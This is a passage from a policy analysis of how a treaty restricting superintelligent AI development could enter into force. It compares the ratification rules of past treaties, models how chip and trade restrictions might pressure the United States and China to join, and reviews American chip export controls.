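American resistance is the most obvious obstacle. *US pushes ‘hands-off’ AI regulation at G20 amid China rivalry* (The News International, 2026) reported in September that the United States, then chairing the G20, was promoting light regulation. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. The Greek news site Enikos, citing Politico, describes a plan for a "coalition of the willing" that faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions, internal disagreements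 and a very tight schedule.

Britain has also weakened its position by delaying legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. A binding British law would give other countries a model to copy and show that the government was ready to restrict frontier laboratories in Britain, such as Google DeepMind.

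The G20 normally works by consensus, but its other members can act without the United States. When the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the leaders who attended adopted a declaration over its objections. Burnham could try the same in 2027 if the United States will not agree. Such a declaration would not be binding, and it would not include the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute.

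## Whose ratification should bring the treaty into force?

A treaty's entry-into-force clause determines whether the United States or China can block the treaty, and whether one might have to stop AI training while the other continues. Strict ratification requirements protect states from being bound before others, but they give more states a veto. Looser requirements let the treaty take effect sooner, though perhaps without the states that matter most.

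| Rule | Example | Who can block it alone? | Can it start without an important state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number of states | Chemical Weapons Convention: any 65 states | Nobody | Yes |
| Named states | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty: 44 listed states | Every listed state | Only if the state is not on the list |
| A share of the regulated activity | Kyoto Protocol (one of two conditions): 55% of industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions | Any state whose absence leaves too small a share | Yes, if the others have enough |
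| Named states plus a number | Non-Proliferation Treaty: the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | Each of the three named states | Yes, if nobody named it |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 20 months after it opened for signature. France and China already had nuclear weapons, but they were not among the states whose ratification was required, and they did not join until 1992. If the negotiators had required their ratification too, the treaty might have taken effect 22 years later than it did.

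### The test ban and its 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would ban all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed. Britain, China and Russia did not want it to bind them while India, Israel and Pakistan stayed free to test. The negotiators therefore listed 44 states that had taken part in the 1996 talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 have ratified it.

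India had already objected that the text set no timetable for nuclear disarmament. It also complained that the list pressured it to join against its will, and in August 1996 it blocked consensus at the talks in Geneva. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on September 10 by 158 votes to 3. President Clinton signed it two weeks later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

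Thirty years later, nine of the 44 are still missing.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Ratified, then withdrew its ratification | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), according to the press release *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). This did not bring the treaty closer to taking effect, because Tonga is not one of the states whose ratification is required. States that have ratified have held conferences since 1999 to encourage the rest, but they cannot waive the requirement.

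Several of the states that have not ratified seem to be waiting for others to go first. Pakistan has long said that it would not sign before India, and many analysts expect China to ratify only after the United States does.

### The Senate vote and Russia's reversal

President Clinton sent the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the Senate in 1997. Republican leaders left it there for two years and then scheduled a vote at short notice. When it was clear the treaty would lose, Clinton and 62 senators asked for a delay, but the vote went ahead on October 13, 1999. Forty-eight senators voted for the treaty, 51 voted against it, and one voted "present", leaving it 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might someday need to test its own weapons to keep them reliable. No president has asked for a second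 vote.

Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000. On November 2, 2023, President Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing the ratification, which he said matched the American position. Russia kept its signature and its monitoring stations, and said it would not test unless the United States did. Because the treaty was not in force, Russia needed only a domestic law to withdraw its ratification. If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

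### What works without entry into force

A preparatory commission in Vienna has built most of the treaty's monitoring system. It has certified more than 300 of 337 planned stations and laboratories, which record shock waves and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. But the treaty allows on-site inspections of suspicious sites only once it takes effect. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring.

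North Korea is the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion this century. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), from a physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, goes further and says every signatory is complying. But Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that President Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny, and that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

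The CTBT probably deserves only part of the credit for the long pause in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiations on the treaty had begun. Between them they had carried out more than 1,700 tests, and they could learn much of what they still needed from computers and laboratory experiments. AI companies, by contrast, each still expect their next large training run to be valuable. A superintelligence treaty stuck awaiting ratification might get its inspectors trained and its monitoring equipment built, but it would have no existing halt to preserve.

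If a treaty names the states that must ratify it before it enters into force, a long list can make entry into force much less likely. Suppose each named state has a 90% chance of ratifying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them ratify is 81% with two states and about 1% with 44. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because real governments influence each other.

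### How Russia came to decide Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, set emissions targets for industrialized countries. It would take effect 90 days after 55 states had ratified it, including industrialized countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

| Country or bloc | Share of the 1990 total |
|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% |
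| European Union (15 members) | 24.2% |
| Russia | 17.4% |
| Japan | 8.5% |
| Canada | 3.3% |
| Australia | 2.1% |
| Others | 8.4% |

At first no state could block the protocol alone, because that took a share of more than 45% and even the United States had less. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the protocol. The remaining countries had 63.9% between them, only 8.9 points more than required, so the protocol could not enter into force without Russia, which had 17.4%. Japan, with 8.5%, fell just short of a veto until Australia also refused to ratify, which cut the margin to 6.8 points and gave Japan a veto too.

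Japan and the EU ratified the Kyoto Protocol in mid-2002. By the fall of 2004, well over 100 states had ratified it, but the industrialized countries among them accounted for only 44.2% of the emissions counted toward entry into force. Russia's ratification raised the total to 61.6% on November 18, 2004, and the protocol took effect on February 16, 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

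Russia used its position well. In November 2001 the other parties nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by managed forests, from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Putin said the same day that this was bound to help Russia's attitude to Kyoto. The EU and Russia might have reached a trade deal anyway, and Russia did not join the WTO until 2012.

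Russia had also obtained a very easy target in 1997, before it held a veto. It had to keep its emissions from exceeding their 1990 level, and the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut them by about a third. It could therefore hope to sell its unused allowance to other countries.

The 2015 Paris Agreement also required ratification by 55 states accounting for 55% of emissions, but it counted global emissions. China had about 20% of these and the United States about 18%, so even together they could not have blocked the agreement. It took effect in less than a year. A share rule gives no country a veto when many countries contribute to the problem, but AI compute is far more concentrated than emissions.

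### What would a share rule do with AI compute?

If a treaty enters into force only after states with a share *t* of the world's AI compute have ratified it, any state with a share larger than 1 − *t* can block it alone. According to Epoch AI's customs estimate, the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, China has 10% and all other countries have 18%.

| Required share | Can the United States block? | Can China block? | Smallest group that could start it |
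|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | No | The United States alone, or China with some others |
| 55% | Yes | No | The United States alone |
| 85% | Yes | No | The United States with most of the others, or with China and a few others |
| 91% | Yes | Yes | The United States and China with half of the others |

Kyoto's thresholds would work badly here. A treaty that needed 55 states and 55% of compute could enter into force with the United States and 54 countries that have no AI industry. The United States would then have to stop training while China could continue. American officials would anticipate this and wait for China to ratify first, so in practice the rule would give the United States, but not China, a veto.

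China gets a veto only if the treaty requires ratification by countries with more than 90% of the world's compute. But at 91%, any group of other countries with more than 9% could also block the treaty, and the other countries together have twice that. Some of them could do what Russia did and ask for something in return for ratifying.

Whether China could block the treaty also depends on what negotiators count. If they counted chips instead of computing power, China's share would be about 18%, and it could block the treaty if the required share were above 82%. If they counted computing power by owner, China's share would be just over 5%, and the required share would have to be almost 95% for China to block. Each country would have an obvious reason to prefer one method.

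Each state's share would also be harder to establish than under Kyoto, whose negotiators used emissions figures that governments had already reported. The most reliable figures for AI would come from the chip registers that both drafts require, but states would submit those only after the treaty took effect, within 120 days. Negotiators would have to agree on estimates beforehand and fix them in an annex, because the shares would otherwise keep changing. If China's share fell from 10% to 8%, for example, it would lose its veto under a 91% rule.

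Naming the United States and China in the entry-into-force clause would give each of them a veto, and no other country one, without officials having to count chips first. Both countries can already block any treaty that depends on their participation, so naming them concedes very little.

### What do the AI drafts say?

Neither the MIRI agreement nor the book draft has a clause on ratification or entry into force. In their notes, Scher and colleagues say a viable agreement would need both the United States and China as parties, but none of their 15 articles requires this.

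Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that does not specify when it takes effect does so once every state that negotiated it has agreed to be bound, unless the negotiators agree otherwise. (The United States never ratified the Convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law.) This default could work well for the MIRI agreement. If only the United States and China negotiated the text, the treaty would need only their two ratifications.

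The same omission is much riskier in the book draft, which envisages a broad UN-style institution. If 100 governments negotiated the treaty, all 100 would have to ratify it, an even harder condition than the CTBT's. *If Anyone Builds It* also reserves five council seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council but doesn't specify what happens to a seat if its holder stays out of the treaty. The council needs two-thirds of its members for a quorum, so it could still meet with the American and Chinese seats empty.

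An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), required ratification by only two states, and any two would do. Its ban on AI systems above 10^24 FLOP would start 60 days after the second ratification, so Tonga and Iceland could bring it into force. That would create a legal text for others to join, and its first members would give up almost nothing, but it would not reassure Washington or Beijing. If the United States and Britain ratified, the cap would bind American companies but not Chinese ones.

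The date of entry into force also matters because both newer drafts allow people to keep using models trained before it. A company that expects a ban in 18 months has a strong reason to finish the largest training run it can before then. Lawyers could argue for years about whether one more training run would defeat the purpose of a treaty that a state had signed. Drafters could remove much of the incentive by using the date of signature as the cutoff instead, so that any larger model trained after signature would have to be switched off when the treaty entered into force.

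### Which groups would pass the 20% test?

The middle-power agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. ControlAI wants a coalition big enough to put real pressure on the United States and China but that could form without either of them. Until the coalition reaches both thresholds, governments can show each other that they are willing to join without yet provoking Washington or Beijing.

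No country could block this agreement alone, because it would need ratification by countries with more than 80% of either world GDP or world population. But some groups of countries would find the population test much harder to meet than the GDP test. The table uses approximate 2025 figures, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
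| European Union | 18% | 5–6% | No |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | 27% | 9% | No |
| EU and the CPTPP trade pact | 32% | 13% | No |
| EU and India | 21–22% | 23% | Yes |

The EU is the natural core of such a coalition. Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance* notes that the EU's GDP at current prices is larger than China's. But the EU alone narrowly fails the GDP test and has barely a quarter of the required population.

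The second group includes most of the suppliers that AI developers depend on, yet it would not have enough people to start the agreement.

The CPTPP is a trade agreement whose 12 members include Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and Mexico. CEPS's *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and why this has become a global necessity* (2026) discusses it as an existing structure that a middle-power coalition could build on, and Chatham House thinks the quickest way to form a third economic pole is to build on the CPTPP's dialogue with the EU. The CPTPP and the EU together produce almost a third of the world's output, but they too fall short on population.

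Adding India, which has nearly 18% of the world's people, can bring a coalition over the population threshold. A coalition can reach the threshold without India, but only with difficulty. Even together, the EU, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh have slightly less than 20% of the world's population. This would give India a strong bargaining position, and it has refused to join either the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the CTBT.

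A population test gives poorer countries a say, which might make the agreement look less like a rich countries' club, but it doesn't measure well how much pressure members could put on AI developers. The EU and India could start the agreement alone and would immediately have to restrict trade with both superpowers, while American data centers kept receiving South Korean memory and Taiwanese processors. The United States and India would also pass the test, so it does not guarantee a coalition of middle powers. ControlAI could add a third condition, such as the membership of countries that make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory or most of its lithography machines. This would give South Korea or the Netherlands a veto, but the agreement would not start until its members could withhold supplies that AI developers need.

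### Starting some duties early

States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally, before it takes effect. Eight countries, including the United States and Britain, began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way in January 1948. The arrangement was meant to be temporary, but it lasted until the WTO replaced it in 1995. Governments accepted it for so long partly because they did not have to change existing laws that conflicted with many of the agreement's rules.

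A superintelligence treaty could use provisional application for chip registers, visits to data centers and tests of verification equipment. The United States and China would then have reliable figures before either had to commit to a halt. The halt is harder to apply provisionally, because a president who lacks the legal power to stop private companies from training models does not gain it by signing a treaty. A state can also normally end provisional application just by notifying the others that it does not intend to join.

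Sometimes a willing group can go ahead with rules that a larger body has not adopted. In March 2026, 66 WTO members and other participants adopted interim arrangements to bring digital trade rules into force while they keep trying to add those rules to the WTO's rulebook, according to WITA's *A Middle Power Agenda for the Global Trading System*. Digital trade rules are useful to the countries that adopt them even if others stay out. A cap on training is much less useful in that case, but shared reporting standards could work this way.

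### Duties that wait for a rival

The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, would bind the states that ratified it only once every country in the region had ratified and the outside powers had accepted related commitments. But any state could waive these conditions for itself. Mexico and others did so, and the treaty took effect among them in April 1969.

Brazil ratified in 1968 without waiving the conditions, so the treaty did not yet bind it. Its rival Argentina had not ratified. Argentina joined in January 1994, and Brazil waived the conditions four months later. For the 25 years before Argentina joined, the treaty was in force among other countries without binding either rival alone.

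A superintelligence treaty could copy this almost directly. The cap on training in the United States and China would start 30 days after both had ratified, while other members could accept it at once. If China ratified first, the cap would not bind it until the United States had ratified too. This would suit two cautious countries that would each accept the cap if the other did.

Such a ratification requires little of a government, so it would be weak evidence that the government wants the treaty. A government that never expected its rival to ratify could do it for the publicity. It would still be more informative than a speech, because the rival could hold the government to it by ratifying too.

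### Deadlines

Brazil and Argentina took decades, and governments worried about superintelligence would not have that long. Algorithms would also keep improving while governments ratified, making a fixed training limit less effective, so a slow treaty might need a lower limit by the time it took effect.

A treaty's entry rule can become easier to meet after a set date. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, the trade pact that preceded the CPTPP, would have entered into force once all 12 signatories ratified it. After two years, six would have been enough if together they had 85% of the group's GDP. But the United States had about 60% of that GDP and Japan about 17%, so either country could still have blocked it. The agreement could not enter into force after Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017.

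The other 11 signatories of the Trans-Pacific Partnership wrote a new clause that required only six ratifications and had no GDP threshold. Their new agreement, the CPTPP, took effect in December 2018. They could go ahead without the United States because lower tariffs among 11 countries were still worth having. A superintelligence treaty without China or the United States would lose much more of its purpose.

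A deadline should probably not bring the American cap into force without China, or the Chinese cap without the United States. Instead, if one of them had not ratified within, say, a year, the other could be released from any provisional halt, while the remaining members kept their inspections and chip registers and began restricting exports to the holdout. That would penalize the holdout without leaving its rival to halt alone.

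## Can chip and trade restrictions make staying out cost more than joining?

An entry rule can protect a state from being bound before its rival, but it does not give the state a reason to join. As an incentive to join, the drafts offer members chips and computing power that outsiders could not buy. Similar restrictions helped bring China and India into the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and helped persuade the US Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention. In both cases, though, the reluctant countries gave up far less by joining than the United States or China would give up under a halt on AI.

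### What would outsiders lose, and what would members gain?

Under the MIRI agreement, members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. The machines matter more in the long run because, as Scher and colleagues point out, AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. Even sales of machines between members would need American and Chinese consent, because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

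A less noticeable clause covers other advanced chips, defined in the draft as those made with 28-nanometer or newer methods. That technology dates from about 2011, so the clause would include many chips in phones, cars and internet routers. Members could sell these to an outsider only with the technical body's authorization. If the body often refused, a country with no interest in AI could be unable to build cars. This may be the most powerful economic threat in the text, and it would also do the most damage to bystanders.

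Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would check that nobody used them for banned training. Scher and colleagues mention that members could also end these rentals and cut off outsiders' access to AI models over the internet. MIRI would add import bans on AI services from non-members, so that their companies could not undercut competitors that follow the rules. Such a ban could hurt a company that sells subscriptions, but it would do much less against free open-weight models, including the strongest Chinese ones.

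In return, members could use the coalition's data centers for medicine, industry and other permitted purposes. Poorer members would get technical help and money toward monitoring. MIRI expects the United States and China to pay for most of the monitoring in the early years, which would make joining cheaper for small countries later.

Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed an earlier, less demanding plan, in which an international body would certify whether each country regulates AI to an agreed standard, much as existing bodies do for aviation and shipping. States could then refuse to sell AI hardware to uncertified countries. A government could qualify by supervising its companies, without stopping them from training larger models.

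### Who controls the chip supply chain?

| Step | Main suppliers now | China's own capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and other American companies | Huawei and several smaller designers |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (American), Siemens (German) | Tools mostly for simpler chips |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Dutch) | A prototype |
| Processor manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwanese) | SMIC, using older machines |
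| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korean), Micron (American) | CXMT, still at an early stage |
| Packaging processors with memory | Mainly TSMC | Several domestic companies |
| Large data centers | Mainly American companies | Alibaba, Huawei and others |

According to MIRI, a couple of TSMC plants make almost all the processors for AI chips. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies could therefore make it "virtually impossible" for any other country to produce the best AI hardware. Outsiders would also lose capacity as their existing chips wore out.

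Chip and trade restrictions could give countries such as Brazil or Saudi Arabia a strong reason to join, but this argument assumes that the United States and China have already joined. If the United States stayed out, the coalition would have to do without American chip designs, software and cloud companies. If China stayed out, it would still have its own complete supply chain, though a much worse one at nearly every step. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, but it had not yet produced working chips.

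### How large does a coalition have to be?

Economists have studied this problem mainly for climate treaties. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) found that when outsiders face no penalty, stable climate agreements have only two or three members. As an agreement grows, each member has to cut emissions more, so leaving becomes more attractive. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, with an average carbon price a fifth as high as it should be.

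Nordhaus then added a uniform tariff on everything that outsiders sell to members. A fairly low tariff was enough to attract most countries, as long as the agreement set a carbon price of about $50 per ton or less. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Lashkaripour 2025) tested the idea with a newer model of world trade. Such a club achieved 33–68% of what ideal worldwide carbon pricing would. Carbon border taxes that were not used as a threat achieved only 3.4%.

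The same reasoning gives a simple rule for an AI treaty. Suppose that joining would cost a country *C*, that it would gain *F* by staying out and continuing to develop AI, and that losing all of the trade that members restrict would cost it *P*. If members account for a share *s* of that trade, staying out is worth *F* − *sP* and joining is worth −*C*. The country does better by joining when

*s* > (*C* + *F*)/*P*.

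If *C* + *F* is larger than *P*, no coalition is big enough. The figures below, in billions of dollars a year, are invented to illustrate the rule.

| Imaginary country | *C* | *F* | *P* | Share of its trade that members need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys AI services and has no frontier companies | 2 | 1 | 30 | 10% |
| Has some AI companies and a chip industry | 20 | 20 | 100 | 40% |
| Leads in AI and has its own chip supply | 200 | 400 | 300 | 200%, so it never joins |

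The rule is too optimistic in one respect, because it ignores the trade with outsiders that a country must give up when it joins. Losing that trade costs the country (1 − *s*)*P*, so a small coalition hurts its own members more than it hurts outsiders. The required share rises to 1/2 + (*C* + *F*)/2*P*. The country that only buys AI services would join only once members made up 55% of its trade, and the one with a chip industry would wait for 70%.

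The same problem arises if outsiders retaliate. Nordhaus assumed that all countries would agree beforehand not to, which Barrett calls implausible in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Climate Change*. Barrett describes a five-player laboratory game in which trade stops between those who join and those who don't. A player who joins alone gets 2 points but would get 17 by staying out. If three of the other four have joined, joining gives 17 points and staying out gives 14. The tipping point is two and a half other players, which matches the second rule exactly (with *C* + *F* = 3 and *P* = 12). The game has two stable outcomes, one in which everybody joins and one in which nobody does.

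Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, compared two ways of starting such a game. When any one player could impose the link between trade and cooperation on everyone, groups tried it more often but also failed more often. When the link took effect only if the number of players voting for it passed the tipping point, fewer groups tried it, but more succeeded and players did better overall.

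This is a good reason for a treaty to delay its trade penalties until its membership is large. The middle-power agreement's first members would account for a fifth of world GDP, which is probably too little unless they control goods that outsiders cannot buy elsewhere. Memory chips and lithography machines might qualify, but most other goods would not.

### Would members really impose the penalties?

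A threat works only if the target believes it. The economist Barrett (2008) observes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that more severe penalties are usually less believable. One reason is that severe trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them and may start a trade war.

A threat to stop selling chips is more believable than a threat of a general embargo. If members think an outsider might build a superintelligence, refusing to sell it chips makes them safer whether or not it joins. Refusing to buy its cars or wheat makes them safer only if it pushes the outsider to join, so members would have more reason to drop a general embargo once the cost became unpopular. Even a chip ban has powerful opponents, though, because chipmakers would lose customers.

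Trade threats have worked on the United States before. In 2002 it imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a likely swing state in the 2004 election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European ones would have started. But he gave up only tariffs, which were worth much less to the country than its lead in AI is now.

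### Why is the lever weakest against the United States and China?

Relative to the size of their economies, *P* is smaller for the United States and China than for most other countries with advanced technology. Exports are about 11% of GDP in the United States and 20% in China, compared with more than 40% in Germany and South Korea. The United States and China also have enormous domestic markets where their AI companies can keep earning money.

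A complete cutoff of Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory would still be extremely expensive for American AI companies. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection, and the chips already in the United States would keep working.

The United States has already cut China off from much of what a coalition could threaten to withhold. China cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips, so it has less to fear from a treaty that would block those purchases. The coalition could still threaten to cut off China's remaining imports of machines and parts, and its access to rented chips abroad.

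The two powers also have the most to gain by staying out, although *F* depends heavily on what their leaders believe. Trade pressure would hardly move a president who expected permanent dominance, and a president who expected extinction would join without it. It can change the decision only when a government's beliefs fall between these extremes, such as when it thinks AI is valuable but doubts that it can win.

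### How did the Montreal Protocol bring in China and India?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals once widely used in refrigerators and spray cans. It took effect on January 1, 1989. A year later its parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them either. Parties also agreed to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Negotiators had considered a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them. Barrett reports that experts found this impracticable, and the parties never adopted it.

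Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how each new member shrank the market for outsiders' refrigerants, until countries had little choice but to join.

China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Both had hundreds of millions of people who did not yet own a refrigerator, and rich countries had done nearly all the damage to the ozone layer. The protocol already gave developing countries with low CFC use ten extra years to comply, but China and India also wanted money and access to the technology for making substitutes.

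They got much of this in London in June 1990. The parties set up a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. The parties also promised to transfer technology for substitutes on fair and favorable terms. The fund began operating on January 1, 1991, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. China joined on June 14, 1991, and India on June 19, 1992. As developing countries, both had until 2010 to phase out CFCs.

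Researchers disagree about how much the trade ban contributed to the Montreal Protocol's success. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes that success to the negotiations that produced the fund and the rules on technology. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used ratification dates to estimate how countries influenced each other. Barrett and Dannenberg cite Wagner's work as evidence that early ratifications caused later ones because of the trade restriction.

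The import ban and the fund arrived within about a year of each other, so the timing doesn't show which one led countries to join. Both probably contributed, since the ban raised the cost of staying out, while the fund and the 2010 deadline lowered the cost of joining.

Barrett says the parties never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. This seems slightly too strong, as the import ban was legally in effect from 1990, when China and India had not yet joined. A committee also reviewed data from non-parties to decide which deserved an exemption, according to IIASA, a research institute in Austria. A similar exemption in an AI treaty would let Taiwan follow the rules and keep trading without becoming a party.

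Protecting the ozone layer was also unusually easy. Barrett notes that ozone loss harmed every country, that substitutes for CFCs cost relatively little, and that the companies making CFCs were best placed to sell them. An AI company that stopped training stronger models would have no substitute to sell. The United States, Japan, the Soviet Union and most of Western Europe had joined the treaty by the time the trade ban began, so the largest producers were using the ban against smaller ones.

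### How did the Chemical Weapons Convention press the Senate?

The Chemical Weapons Convention put the United States under pressure. The convention was to take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. Hungary became the 65th on October 31, 1996, which set the date at April 29, 1997. The United States had signed the convention in January 1993, but the Senate had not yet approved it. The treaty's supporters had called off a vote in September 1996 because they expected to lose.

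The convention sorts chemicals into three lists and restricts trade in each differently:

- **Chemicals with almost no use except as weapons:** Parties could not trade these with non-parties at all.
- **Ingredients for weapons with some industrial uses:** Parties had to stop trading these with non-parties after three years.
- **Common industrial chemicals:** Parties had to obtain a certificate of their intended use before exporting them to non-parties.

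The American chemical industry's main trade association estimated that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. The industry had helped negotiators work out the inspection rules, and it lobbied senators to approve the treaty. If the United States missed the treaty's deadline, it would also have no seat on the new organization's first governing council, and Americans could not serve as inspectors.

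The Senate approved the convention on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. The United States ratified it the next day, four days before the deadline, and China submitted its own ratification the same day. China may have been waiting for the United States, though the deadline alone could explain the timing.

President Clinton had to make concessions to win the vote, including a reorganization of the government's foreign policy agencies that Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, had long wanted. The Senate also attached 28 conditions, one of which forbids inspectors to take chemical samples out of the United States for analysis. In 1998 Congress let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The trade rules and the deadline helped bring the United States into the treaty, but the sampling condition and the 1998 law weakened the inspections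 it had to accept.

The $600 million was only about 1% of American chemical exports. A threat this small could work because the United States had little to give up by joining. Congress had ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of its existing chemical weapons, and the companies affected by the trade rules wanted the treaty. But Nvidia and the leading AI laboratories would lose far more if the United States joined an AI halt than if it were excluded, and they would probably lobby against joining.

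### What have American chip controls done so far?

The United States has been testing how well chip restrictions work against China since 2022. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* traces much of the government's authority to impose them to a 2018 law that covers both commercial and military goods. The restrictions have changed almost every year.

| Date | American rule | What followed |
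|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on sales of the most powerful AI chips | Nvidia sold China a modified chip, the H800 |
| October 2023 | Ban extended to the H800 | Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20 |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of high-bandwidth memory | China banned exports of several key metals to the United States |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | Washington reversed course that summer |
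| December 2025 to January 2026 | Licensed sales of the H200, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government | Beijing at first held up imports |
| November 2026 | Licenses for chips in overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies | Too recent to judge |

Early gaps in export controls let DeepSeek train its R1 model on H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023, as CSIS (2025) notes.

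The United States also needed its allies' help to make the equipment controls work. When Japan tightened its controls in 2023, some officials and business leaders there worried about provoking Beijing and losing Chinese customers, according to the MIT Center for International Studies. A treaty coalition would face the same problem each time it tightened its rules, and it would have more governments to persuade.

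Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. The newest rule closes this gap, which the MIRI agreement would deliberately leave open. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to chips rented abroad.

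### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

There is strong evidence that chip restrictions limit China's hardware. China has far less AI compute than the United States, and Huawei produces only a small fraction of the compute that Nvidia does. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. Moonshot's reported expectation is consistent with this.

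Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls will largely fail to slow China's progress. Smuggling has undermined them, and their designers assumed that the country with the best chips would move fastest, which Chatham House considers out of date. The gap between US and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in compute, which supports this view.

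Both can be right because one is about chips and the other is about models. Chinese companies have made up for much of their chip shortage with better algorithms, rented chips, smuggled chips and answers from American models. Without the controls, they might already have caught up. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, but by much less than the difference in hardware suggests.

Smuggling is a particular problem for the drafts. If smugglers have supplied as much of China's compute as Epoch AI estimates, an embargo hurts its target considerably less in practice than on paper. A treaty could make smuggling harder by tracking every chip from the factory, which the United States does not do now. But the treaty could not recover chips that had already reached a country outside it.

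### Have they made China more self-sufficient?

China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority in an industrial plan the following year. But the controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy domestic products, and in 2024 the government started a third fund worth about $47 billion.

American officials offered to license the H200, a much better chip than anything Huawei could supply in quantity, but Chinese officials initially held up imports and told companies to buy it only when necessary. They wanted to protect China's own manufacturers and considered dependence on American chips a greater danger than using worse ones. China would probably also give less weight to an offer of chips under a treaty, since the supplier could stop selling them again.

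China is pursuing self-sufficiency in chips but has not achieved it, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei could fall further behind Nvidia without foreign memory. The controls therefore seem to have increased China's determination faster than its production. If engineers solve the problems with lithography and memory, Chinese output could rise quickly, and a coalition would then have much less to threaten or offer.

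China has also shown that it can retaliate. In late September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on its blacklists. On October 9, China announced broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and some chip-making equipment. After Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of that month, the United States suspended its new restriction for a year, and China did the same with its new controls. Nordhaus had assumed that this kind of trade war would not happen.

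### Winning a race or enforcing a limit

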